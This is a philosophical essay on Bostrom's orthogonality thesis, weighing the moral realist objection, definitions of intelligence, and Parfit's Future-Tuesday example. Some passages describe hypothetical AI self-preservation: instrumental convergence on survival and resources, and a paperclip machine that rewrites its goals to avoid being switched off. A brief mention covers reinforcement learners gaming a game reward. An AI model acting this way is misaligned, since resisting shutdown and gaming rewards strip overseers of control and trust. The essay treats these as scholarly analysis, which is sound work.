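# Intelligence as instrumental rationality in Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, and the moral realist's objection

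## The 2012 paper and the philosophical ideas behind it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper appeared in *Minds and Machines* (volume 22, issue 2, pages 71–85), in a special issue on the philosophy of artificial intelligence edited by Vincent Müller.

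Applied to machines, the thesis means that a system could outthink any human and still have no goal except calculating more digits of pi. A common first reaction is that such an intelligent system would know better, and philosophers can make this objection precise. Suppose there are facts about right and wrong, and that anyone who understands them is moved to act on them. A mind far more intelligent than ours would presumably understand them, and so would not devote itself to pi. Bostrom replies that by "intelligence" he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and that an agent might have that skill in full while lacking whatever it takes to understand morality.

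The paper's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis to argue that even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could endanger people.

Bostrom concludes that we should not simply assume that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human one) will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or scientific curiosity. Designers might be able to build one with those values, but they could also build one that cares only about calculating pi, which he thinks would probably be easier. He adds in a note that the thesis is about which agents are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be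 very hard even for people who knew how to build one.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so evidence that clever people tend to be kinder would not refute it. An opponent has to show that certain combinations of intelligence and goal cannot exist. An argument from moral realism, combined with the right view of motivation, could establish this, so the objection deserves more attention than most.

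### The warning about human motives

Before stating the thesis, Bostrom describes a mistake people make about minds, which is to judge the differences between them by human standards. He suggests that in a space of all possible minds, human minds would form a small, tight cluster. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem to have had wildly different personalities, but only because we compare them with other people. Someone looking at their two brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose.

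People also see human motives where there are none, as when a driver complains that the car didn't want to start. Bostrom borrows a clearer example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated the woman's attractiveness as a property any onlooker would respond to, without considering what a giant insect would find attractive.

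An alien might well care about food, injury or its young because it would have evolved, but a machine need not care about any of these at all. Bostrom's examples are machines whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to maximize the number of paperclips.

The warning against anthropomorphism removes the unjustified expectation that a clever machine would want what clever people want. It has less force against moral realism. A realist may argue that moral facts, unlike attractiveness, bear on any mind that understands them, whether insect or machine. Calling that view anthropomorphic assumes that it is false. Bostrom seems to recognize this, since he addresses moral realism separately, after stating the thesis.

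### Goals, moral facts and motives

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to something else, while a final goal is something it wants for its own sake. If a woman takes a night job only to pay for a nursing course, her wages are an instrumental goal, and she would quit if the course became free. The course may itself be a means to something else, but eventually her reasons end in a final goal, perhaps her children's happiness. Bostrom's own example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do but most people do to avoid trouble. A goal can also be both final and instrumental. Most people want to survive for the sake of surviving and also because they must be alive to finish their projects, whereas a machine might want to survive only for the second reason.

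Instrumental goals can change with new information. If the woman learns that no hospital recognizes the course, she stops wanting wages to pay for it. Final goals can change too. Bostrom mentions people who have no great liking for children but decide to have one, correctly predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. That change comes from experience. A harder question is whether learning a fact, particularly a moral fact, could by itself change a final goal.

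Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone wants or believes. A realist who thinks cheating strangers is wrong would say it is wrong even in a town where everyone approves of it. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. Realism by itself implies nothing about whether the townspeople would stop cheating strangers if they learned it was wrong.

That requires a view about moral motivation. People do not always act as they think they ought, but their moral judgments usually move them at least a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) takes this as the basic phenomenon that philosophers in the area want to understand. They disagree about how closely moral judgment and motivation are connected. Suppose someone sincerely judges that everyone ought to give a tenth of their income to charity. According to motivational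 internalism, she necessarily has some motivation to give, although her wish for a new car may be stronger. Externalists think she could sincerely make the same judgment and have no motivation to give. On their account, when people are motivated, the motivation comes from something beyond the judgment, such as a wish to be decent.

The word "some" matters in the internalist's claim because a motive that is always present may still always be outweighed. A machine with a weak moral motive and a much stronger motive to make paperclips would still make them.

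The remaining idea is the Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, according to which beliefs never move an agent to act without some desire. Someone who believes it will rain won't fetch an umbrella for that reason unless they also want to stay dry. Likewise, a liar who comes to believe that lying is wrong won't stop for that reason unless he has some desire to avoid doing wrong. Bostrom welcomes this theory as support for his thesis but is careful not to rest the thesis on it. If Hume is right, greater intelligence might well give an agent new beliefs, but those beliefs would not bring new goals with them.

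Internalism and the Humean theory are hard to reconcile for anyone who thinks that moral judgments are beliefs. Internalists hold that such a belief always comes with a motive. If, as Humeans think, the motive must come from a desire, it is unclear why every possible mind, including one built to count sand, should have that desire.

### How philosophers divide

Realism and internalism both have substantial support among professional philosophers. The first survey hosted by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, drew answers from 931 philosophers at 99 departments in late 2009. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports the results. About 56% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 28% toward anti-realism. On moral motivation, 35% favored internalism and 30% externalism, while another 15% said they did not know the issue well enough to answer.

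The 2020 survey was larger. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of 1,719 respondents favored moral realism and 26% favored anti-realism. On a separate question with 1,429 respondents, 41% favored internalism and 39% favored externalism, while about a quarter gave some other reply.

The figures for internalism, 35% in 2009 and 41% in 2020, are not directly comparable. The 2020 percentages leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the issue, while the 2009 percentages include them, and the two surveys covered different populations. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* gives a fairer comparison, restricted to similar departments in the two years, in which internalism fell from 35% to 30% and externalism rose from 30% to 33%.

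The objection to Bostrom requires both realism and some form of internalism, so the share of philosophers who hold both would be more informative than either figure alone. The forum post *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* tries to estimate this share from the answers that respondents made public. It excludes respondents without a clear opinion and counts the rest as supporters of orthogonality unless they combine realism and internalism with the view that moral judgments state facts. By this count, 66% support orthogonality and about a third hold all three views.

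Commenters found problems with this, and the writer conceded that the true figure for support might be anywhere from 50% to 80%. One problem is that many philosophers probably had human beings in mind when they answered the question about motivation. A more fundamental problem is that even if there is an objectively correct morality, and believing in it always motivates, a powerful machine might not come to believe in it. The realist has to assume separately that it would, and neither survey asked about that.

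The number of philosophers who accept moral realism helps to explain Bostrom's approach, though it doesn't show whether realism is true. If his argument for orthogonality had required moral realism to be false, more than half of the profession would have rejected that premise. He argues instead that the thesis could hold even if moral realism is true.

### The debate in 2010

Two works from 2010 addressed the question shortly before Bostrom wrote. The better known is David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), a long philosophical study of the idea that intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones, eventually far surpassing human intelligence. Much of it concerns what values such machines would have. If a powerful system valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, Chalmers saw no reason to expect humans to survive in the long run.

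Until then, he had mostly assumed that intelligence and values are independent. He attributes this assumption to Hume, who thought a system could be extremely intelligent and rational and still have arbitrary values. This claim is broader than the Humean theory of motivation, which concerns only what beliefs can do without desires. Immanuel Kant disagreed with Hume and held that some values are more rational than others.

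Chalmers then works out what would follow if Kant were right that rationality constrains values. If intelligence is tied closely enough to rationality, it would constrain values too. A sufficiently intelligent machine might then reject the values of earlier machines as irrational. That would make later machines harder to control, though their values might also be better. Kant went further and held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If so, the intelligence explosion would bring what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion", producing machines that are supermoral as well as superintelligent, and so presumably benign.

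Chalmers lists four ways this reasoning might fail. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, in which case there is no reason to expect intelligence to bring it. Intelligence might affect values without making them more moral. Or Kant might be wrong. Chalmers sympathizes more with Hume, but says he cannot be certain.

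Chalmers had presented the first of these breaks, between intelligence and rationality, as something a person might believe. Two years later, Bostrom made it part of what he meant by "intelligence".

In a footnote, Chalmers also grants that a machine could have a Humean design, with its goals kept separate from its reasoning about facts and means, "at least in limited systems". He does not find it obvious that all AIs will have such a design, that human beings have it, or that it is an effective way to build AI. The qualification about limited systems is awkward for Bostrom because his thesis concerns every level of intelligence, including the highest.

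The other work is *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, a short conference paper by Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman (2010). Fox and Shulman considered three ways greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat people well. Good behavior might benefit the agent, the agent might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all of these insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent machine unless its makers had deliberately arranged for them.

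Fox began LessWrong's wiki entry *Benevolence*, in which he and other editors set out the reasoning. People often cooperate because they expect something in return, want a good reputation or live in a society that punishes cheats. These pressures work between agents of roughly equal power. A machine much more intelligent than humans would not need to care about human rewards and punishments. People also sometimes come to value kindness for itself, a moral shift that the entry traces to Kant. The editors think this shift is unlikely in a powerful machine, because an agent that changes its goals usually makes its present ones less likely to be achieved.

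Bostrom's 2012 paper relies on the same point about goals but allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal if potential partners could check that it had done so and would otherwise refuse to deal with it. This helps humans only if the machine still needs them as partners, which depends on how powerful it is relative to them.

Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reported on a talk by Fox and agreed with his main conclusion, that people should engineer benevolence into such machines rather than wait for it to emerge. Cannon was less convinced that a machine would never adjust its goals. He pointed out that humans and even existing programs have competing goals and shift between them with the context, and he questioned whether an intelligence too inflexible to do this would really be a superintelligence. The answer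 depends partly on what the word means. On Bostrom's definition, it is fairly clear that an agent that is good at achieving its final goal is not less intelligent for refusing to revise it.

Fox and Shulman's point about changing goals applies to an agent that judges a proposed new goal by its old ones. The moral realist can object that an agent might gain a motive without making that judgment. A driver who sees that a bridge is down believes it without first asking whether the belief would suit her plans. If an agent comes to understand moral truths in the same way, and that understanding motivates it, then it gains the motive without first judging it by its old goals. The realist could therefore accept nearly everything in the 2010 paper and still reject its conclusion.

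Bostrom's definition of intelligence as means-end skill was also meant to deal with this opponent, but it is a further question whether it settles the realist's objection or only sidesteps it. Settling an objection requires a reason to think it fails, while sidestepping it only requires restating the claim in terms the objection doesn't conflict with. Suppose someone says that a person can be highly educated and cruel, and a critic answers that true education includes learning kindness. The speaker can fairly sidestep this by replying that by "educated" she only meant having a degree. But if the critic had claimed that nobody can get through a degree without becoming kind, the same reply would be useless, and she would have to produce a cruel graduate.

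## How the paper defines intelligence

Bostrom defines intelligence twice in section 1.2 of the paper. Just before stating the orthogonality thesis, he equates it roughly with the capacity for instrumental reasoning. A page later, he says he means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He gives this second definition while discussing Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, to explain how someone might be irrational and still intelligent.

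Suppose a woman wants to open a bakery by spring. She uses means-end reasoning to work out what she needs, such as premises, an oven and a license. She uses planning to put the steps in a workable order, applying for the license first because it takes three months. She uses prediction to judge, for instance, whether enough people on the street will buy bread. She could do all of this very well without ever asking whether a bakery is worth wanting.

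Philosophers often treat instrumental rationality as a kind of coherence among a person's ends, beliefs and intentions. The second wording requires more than that, because it includes skill at prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) has an example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a certain bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. Her intention to mix it with tonic fits her desire and her belief. One mislabeled bottle wouldn't make her less intelligent on Bostrom's definition, but regularly mistaking petrol for gin would, even if her intentions always followed from her beliefs.

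Bostrom's inclusion of prediction in his definition gives the moral realist a basis for an objection. John Danaher, who writes on law and philosophy, argued in the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) that means-end skill must include the ability to form accurate beliefs about the world. If there are moral facts, accurate beliefs about the world might include beliefs about them. Bostrom has some room to reply, because he remarks in parentheses that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain, though he doesn't say that morality would be one of the exceptions.

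The phrase "in general" also matters, because it makes intelligence a general ability. Without it, "intelligent" might just mean good at getting what you in particular want, and a creature with easily satisfied wants would count as highly intelligent. Bostrom's later remarks on cognitive enhancement show that he means the general ability, since he treats the amount an agent needs as dependent on its goals and circumstances. He considers the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, to be an agent that does well enough with less intelligence. Similarly, someone with inconsistent probability estimates could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but she has little reason to fix them if she never bets.

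### The two axes

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point represents a possible agent. "Orthogonal" literally means at right angles, but Danaher points out in a 2012 post that the more useful sense comes from statistics and computer science, where two properties are orthogonal if they can vary independently.

Two properties can be plotted on perpendicular axes even if they aren't independent. Height and weight can be plotted this way, but no adult is two meters tall and weighs five kilos. A moral realist can therefore accept Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals while maintaining that the region that combines great intelligence with immoral goals is empty.

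Bostrom argues otherwise in one sentence, saying that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. This is plausible because a good search seems to involve much the same things (considering many options, judging their consequences accurately) whatever the goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, supports the claim with a thought experiment. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid.

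The people in this story have ordinary human reasons for wanting the money, so the story shows that very intelligent minds can reason about paperclips. It doesn't show that such a mind could have paperclips as its only final goal. Yudkowsky recognizes this gap and distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that some possible agent pursues the goal, from a strong form, that wanting paperclips need not make the agent any worse at getting them than the well-paid humans would be. He accepts that the strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because some defect in self-reflection kept it from seeing how pointless they were. The realist thinks something like this is true.

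### What "more or less" excludes

The thesis covers "more or less" any level of intelligence and "more or less" any goal, and Bostrom gives three examples of possible exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to have very complex goals, because it would lack the memory to hold them. An agent may also need a minimum amount of processing power, and perhaps intelligence, to have goals at all. A list of aims stored in a machine's files would not be the machine's goals if the list never affected its decisions. The third example is a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

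In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong writes more bluntly that the thesis is false if taken literally. He gives the further example of wanting to impress people who want you to be less efficient, a goal that refers indirectly to the agent's intelligence. He also argues that complexity rules out some goals at the high end of the intelligence scale as well as the low end. An agent could hardly function as an intelligent being if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower thesis, which excludes goals of unmanageable complexity and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

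Other agents can also create exceptions. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip-making machine that has just become intelligent enough to realize that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switched it off. Because its goals have changed, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

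In this story the machine's goals depend on its intelligence, since a less intelligent machine would not have seen the need to change. Miller and colleagues conclude that the thesis fails if it means that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, but not if it means only that each pairing is possible in some environment. They also think it holds in full for a machine far more powerful than anything around it, the case that worries Bostrom most.

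All these exceptions concern memory, self-reference or bargaining, and none excludes a goal for being bad or not worth pursuing. If the realist is right, a sufficiently intelligent agent could not devote itself to any seriously immoral goal, which would rule out far more goals than "more or less" can reasonably cover. Still, Danaher raised a fair question about Bostrom's first example in a 2012 post: if some goals are incompatible with very low intelligence, why couldn't others be incompatible with very high intelligence? Bostrom explains the low-intelligence case by a shortage of memory. A superintelligence would have plenty of memory, so the realist needs another explanation, and moral understanding is the obvious candidate.

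Bostrom's distinction between what is logically possible and what is easy to build also affects which objections are relevant. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, and it might be true of machines developed in a similar way. But it concerns how intelligence tends to arise, so Bostrom could accept it and still hold that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible.

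### The definition as a formula

Bostrom doesn't write his definition as a formula, but expected utility theory is a natural counterpart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. According to the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

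Here *a* is an act and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act, and U(o) measures how much the agent values the outcome. To find the act's expected utility, one multiplies the two numbers for each outcome and adds up the results.

An agent needs intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, to estimate the probabilities well and to search through the available acts, including complicated plans that a less able agent would never think of. These tasks match the two questions that Yudkowsky thinks a paperclip maximizer has to answer: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that would produce a lot of them. Both are questions of fact. The theory doesn't specify U, so U could stand for paperclips, lives saved or anything else.

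Suppose an agent is choosing between two plans. Plan 1 has a 0.9 chance of yielding 1,000 paperclips and saves no one. Plan 2 has a 0.8 chance of yielding 100 paperclips and saving 50 people. A plan that fails yields nothing. The table compares an agent that values only paperclips, an agent that values only lives, and a second agent that values only paperclips but wrongly puts Plan 1's chance of success at 0.05.

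| Agent | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | Plan 1 |
| Rescuer | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | Plan 2 |
| Mistaken paperclip maximizer | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | Plan 2 |

The first two agents agree about every probability and make no mistakes. They choose differently because they want different things, and on Bostrom's definition neither is less intelligent. The third agent makes the same choice as the rescuer, but by mistake. With the correct probability it would have expected 900 paperclips instead of 80, so by its own standard it loses 820. A paperclip maximizer that never thought of Plan 1 would lose just as much because it searched its options poorly. Either error would benefit the 50 people, but both are failures of intelligence.

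An agent can fit the formula without storing U in a separate part of its mind. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Such conditions restrict the pattern of her preferences but not what they are about, so both a saint and a paperclip maximizer could meet them.

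The realist can accept this too. She claims that a mind that estimated P well enough would come to understand moral facts, which would change its U. Giving P and U separate letters is no evidence that they are separate in every possible mind. Armstrong notes that the thesis would be trivially true of an AI built with its utility function as a distinct component, because people could replace that component with any other. But he adds that many designs, including neural networks and human beings, don't work like this. Even for an AI that did, one would have to assume that the design could reach very high intelligence, which Chalmers was willing to grant only for limited systems.

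### Legg and Hutter's measure

The critique *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. Two AI researchers had already tried to do this five years before his paper. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is close to Bostrom's definition, and they turned it into a formula:

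Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit description gives 1/2,048. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess. A crude program that only recorded which actions had brought reward would score higher.

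The most important difference from Bostrom is that in Legg and Hutter's setup, the environment determines the goal. It sends the agent observations and a reward, which is a number indicating how well things are going. In a narrow sense, every agent has the same goal, which is to collect reward, but what earns the reward varies from one environment to the next. The goal therefore doesn't distinguish one agent from another, and the setup has no equivalent of Bostrom's second axis.

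This makes the measure a poor fit for the agents Bostrom has in mind. A brilliant paperclip maximizer that didn't care about the reward signal would score badly in any environment that rewarded something else, unless collecting reward happened to help it make paperclips. An agent with firm moral scruples would also lose points wherever the environment rewarded cruelty. To get a top score, an agent must be willing to do whatever the environment rewards. Under Bostrom's definition, the scrupulous agent can still count as fully intelligent, as long as it is good at finding means to its own ends.

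Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it would be more accurate to have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly. They make it part of the environment because this is simpler and good enough for their purposes. A separate goal system would make it possible to change what an agent was rewarded for while keeping its abilities fixed, which is much closer to Bostrom's graph.

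AI developers already do something similar in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward they specify. Dung observes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that developers can train systems to be very good at maximizing almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely. This is some evidence that skill and goals can vary independently in machines, at least if the reward counts as the system's goal. Dung leaves open whether goals can also vary independently of the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, which a superintelligence would need.

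Quantifying intelligence also creates problems. Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The weights are disputable too. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Bostrom probably does not need a number, because his thesis requires only that some agents be more intelligent than others in his sense, and that the highest levels be compatible with nearly any goal.

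### Prediction as a reason for the definition

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher compares two ways of using "rational". Philosophers sometimes assess a person's motives as well as her reasoning, and would call someone irrational if her great desire was to count all the blades of grass in the world. Economists generally don't assess motives, so they would consider the grass counter as rational as anyone else if her preferences were consistent and she acted on them. Danaher places Bostrom nearer to the economists, but Bostrom also requires great skill at getting what one wants. An incompetent grass counter with consistent preferences might therefore be rational to an economist, but she would not be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

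Both usages are established, but Bostrom chooses instrumental rationality because he considers it the most relevant concept for working out what different kinds of systems would do. He grants that whether a machine's behavior is justified may be an important question, but says it should not lead us to overlook the possibility that a system whose behavior is unjustified could still be very powerful.

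Bostrom then describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers are competent, it will probably pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. And if we know almost nothing about its final goals, we can still expect it to seek things that are useful for nearly any goal. We can predict rather little from intelligence alone, since we also need to know something about the goal or the circumstances. But intelligence does give us reason to expect success, because this kind of intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals, as Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

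This is a good answer to anyone who objects only to the word. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that equating intelligence with instrumental rationality is itself a value judgment, and that intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. That is true, and the choice of definition may influence what developers try to build. But a paperclip maximizer would be just as capable and dangerous if people stopped calling it intelligent. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a machine that could build structures to capture all of a star's energy.

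But the realist also makes a prediction about behavior, that a machine skilled enough at prediction and planning would come to understand morality and then act on it. If she is right, finding out what morality requires is a fourth way to predict what a superintelligence would want. Bostrom can't rule this out by saying that his concept of intelligence, which leaves out moral understanding, predicts behavior best, because whether it does depends partly on whether she is right.

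The definition can still be useful to both sides. Doctors define blood pressure without mentioning salt, so they can ask whether eating salt raises it. Bostrom likewise defines intelligence without mentioning goals, so both sides can ask whether greater intelligence would change an agent's goals. That is a good reason to frame the question this way, but Bostrom needs a different kind of reason to conclude that greater intelligence would leave those goals unchanged.

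## Future-Tuesday Indifference and the separation of intelligence from rationality

Bostrom's example of someone who could be highly intelligent and still irrational comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be, and cares equally about every part of it except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone does. But he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day.

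Parfit rules out the explanations that would make this an ordinary mistake. The man knows that the operation will hurt far more on Tuesday than on Wednesday, and he accepts that the pain will be his. He has no superstition about Tuesdays and knows that they are only part of a conventional calendar. He prefers the worse operation only because it falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks that this is no reason to prefer it, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.

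Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, spells out the argument behind this verdict. A rational person's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences, which are differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. The day of the week is an arbitrary difference in this sense. Someone can rationally prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla because she enjoys the taste more, but the hedonist has no similar reason to treat Tuesdays differently.

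Several popular views still imply that he is not irrational. Many followers of Hume think that nobody needs a reason for a basic preference, and other philosophers allow preferences that there is no reason for or against. Some also think that getting what one wants is good in itself, though this hardly justifies the preference of a man who stops wanting the pain as soon as Tuesday comes. Podgorski considers arbitrariness the most plausible objection to such preferences, but points out that it succeeds only if all these views are wrong.

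Bostrom brings in the hedonist to explain why his thesis is about intelligence and not rationality, a word some philosophers use in a "normatively thicker" sense than he intends. Thick rationality includes judging ends as well as means, so a person can be irrational just because of what she wants. If Parfit is right, the hedonist is irrational in this sense. But he could still compare surgeons carefully, find out which clinics operate on Tuesdays and persuade a reluctant receptionist to give him the slot. Bostrom says he doesn't have to decide whether the man is irrational, as long as we grant that the hedonist isn't necessarily unintelligent.

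Bostrom uses the example to defend his thesis against the objection that no rational agent could have a certain preference. He replies that the thesis was never about agents who are rational in that sense. This reply works as long as skill at prediction and planning would not itself destroy the preference.

### Danaher's objection

John Danaher raised this possibility in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, an early philosophical criticism of the paper, which he posted on April 3, 2012, the month before the date on the journal issue. Besides a separate argument from moral beliefs, he sets out what he calls the "normative rationality objection". It runs roughly as follows:

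1. An intelligent, rational agent could not sustain certain combinations of preferences, or certain pairings of belief and desire.
2. If there are preferences or pairings that an intelligent agent could not sustain, the orthogonality thesis is false.
3. So the orthogonality thesis is false.

The word "rational" appears in the first premise but not in the second. If it means thick rationality, the first premise may well be true, but it doesn't cover agents who are merely intelligent, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Bostrom's distinction between intelligence and rationality addresses this gap. The second premise is also too strong, because Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any goal will do. He could accept Future-Tuesday Indifference as an exception, as he did the urgent desire to be stupid, and keep nearly all of his thesis.

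Danaher anticipates the appeal to Bostrom's definition of intelligence and calls it "a dubious definitional game". He says that if Parfit's example works, it works because people with great skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning could not stay indifferent to their future Tuesday selves. In that case, Bostrom can't set thick rationality aside by defining intelligence as those skills, because anyone who had them would also have at least some thick rationality.

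Danaher's other work helps explain his expectation. In his PhD thesis, he had tried to defend a constructivist view of ethics, which he describes as building moral facts directly out of the basic materials of instrumental rationality. Someone with that view would naturally expect good means-end reasoning to lead to good ends as well as good means.

He is less definite about what would go wrong for the hedonist. He suggests that the indifference might conflict with the agent's other desires, with its beliefs about its own future existence, or with some axiom of choice that requires a special concern for one's future self. Parfit's description excludes a conflict with beliefs, since the hedonist fully accepts that he will be there on Tuesday and that it will hurt. A conflict with his other desires is hard to find too. He cares about pain on six days of the week and not on the seventh, which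 is odd, but a man who likes every vegetable except celery doesn't have contradictory tastes. An axiom requiring concern for one's future self would certainly condemn him. But it would do so by telling him what to care about, and that is thick rationality again. (Some Kantians think that reasoning about means already commits a person to certain ends, which would need an argument of its own.)

Podgorski distinguishes structural requirements of rationality, which concern whether a person's attitudes fit together, from substantive requirements, which concern whether she has good reasons for them. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples breaks a structural requirement, while someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason breaks, at most, a substantive one. Parfit charges the hedonist with a substantive fault, but Danaher needs a structural fault, or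 something close to it, because a good planner might be expected to notice and repair that kind.

The hedonist may have one fault of this kind, which Danaher doesn't mention. He is indifferent on Sunday to the pain he will feel on Tuesday, but he cares about it once Tuesday comes.

### Paying to move the pain

Suppose the hedonist is due to suffer 1 unit of pain on Wednesday. On Sunday, a trader offers to replace it with 10 units on Tuesday for a small fee. We can measure fees in the same units, so that he minds a fee of 1 as much as 1 unit of pain on an ordinary day. On Sunday he doesn't care about the 10 units on Tuesday, so he gains by paying any fee below 1, and he pays 0.5.

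On Tuesday morning, he faces 10 units of pain today instead of 1 tomorrow. He would now gain by paying anything less than 9 to swap back, and the trader charges him 8. He is due to suffer 1 unit on Wednesday, as he was at the start, but he has paid 8.5 in total, and the trader can repeat both trades starting next Sunday.

Philosophers call this scheme a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses how awkward preferences can lead people into a series of decisions that serve their "large-scale, ongoing concerns very badly". The hedonist has at least one ongoing concern, since he minds losing money whatever day it is. On Sunday and on Tuesday, he would rather refuse both trades than accept both. By his own standards he has wasted 8.5 units, which looks like a failure of the skill that Bostrom calls intelligence. This is probably the best case for Danaher's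 charge.

But the hedonist wastes his money only if he forecasts badly. On Sunday he paid for a swap that he was going to undo two days later, which he could have predicted because his preferences change on the same day every week. Prediction is part of intelligence in Bostrom's sense, so a highly intelligent hedonist would predict the reversal. He could then sensibly refuse the first trade, since it would end up costing him 8.5 in fees and still leave him with Wednesday's pain. Or, if the trader will make the swap irreversible for another 0.3, he could sensibly pay that as well, so that he can't undo the swap on Tuesday.

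| What he does | Pain he suffers | Fees | Total cost as he counts it on Sunday | Total cost if Tuesdays count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps, then swaps back | 1 on Wednesday | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Foresees the reversal and refuses | 1 on Wednesday | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Foresees it and makes the swap final | 10 on Tuesday | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.8 |

On Sunday, his best available plan is the one in the bottom row, which is also the worst by any ordinary standard. Better planning has saved him from the trader but has not made him care about Tuesdays. If he can bind himself to a plan, better planning makes his Tuesdays considerably worse.

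Once he plans well, only a conflict between his two sets of ends remains. Two flatmates who share a thermostat can have the same kind of conflict if one likes the flat hot and the other likes it cold. If each pays to undo the other's setting, they waste money, and both would be better off with a truce. Yet neither has to be bad at finding means to ends. The hedonist's case is stranger because he is one man and knows it, but his Sunday and Tuesday plans are likewise good plans for incompatible purposes. On Bostrom's graph, he would stay at the same level of intelligence and move along the axis of goals every Tuesday, then back on Wednesday.

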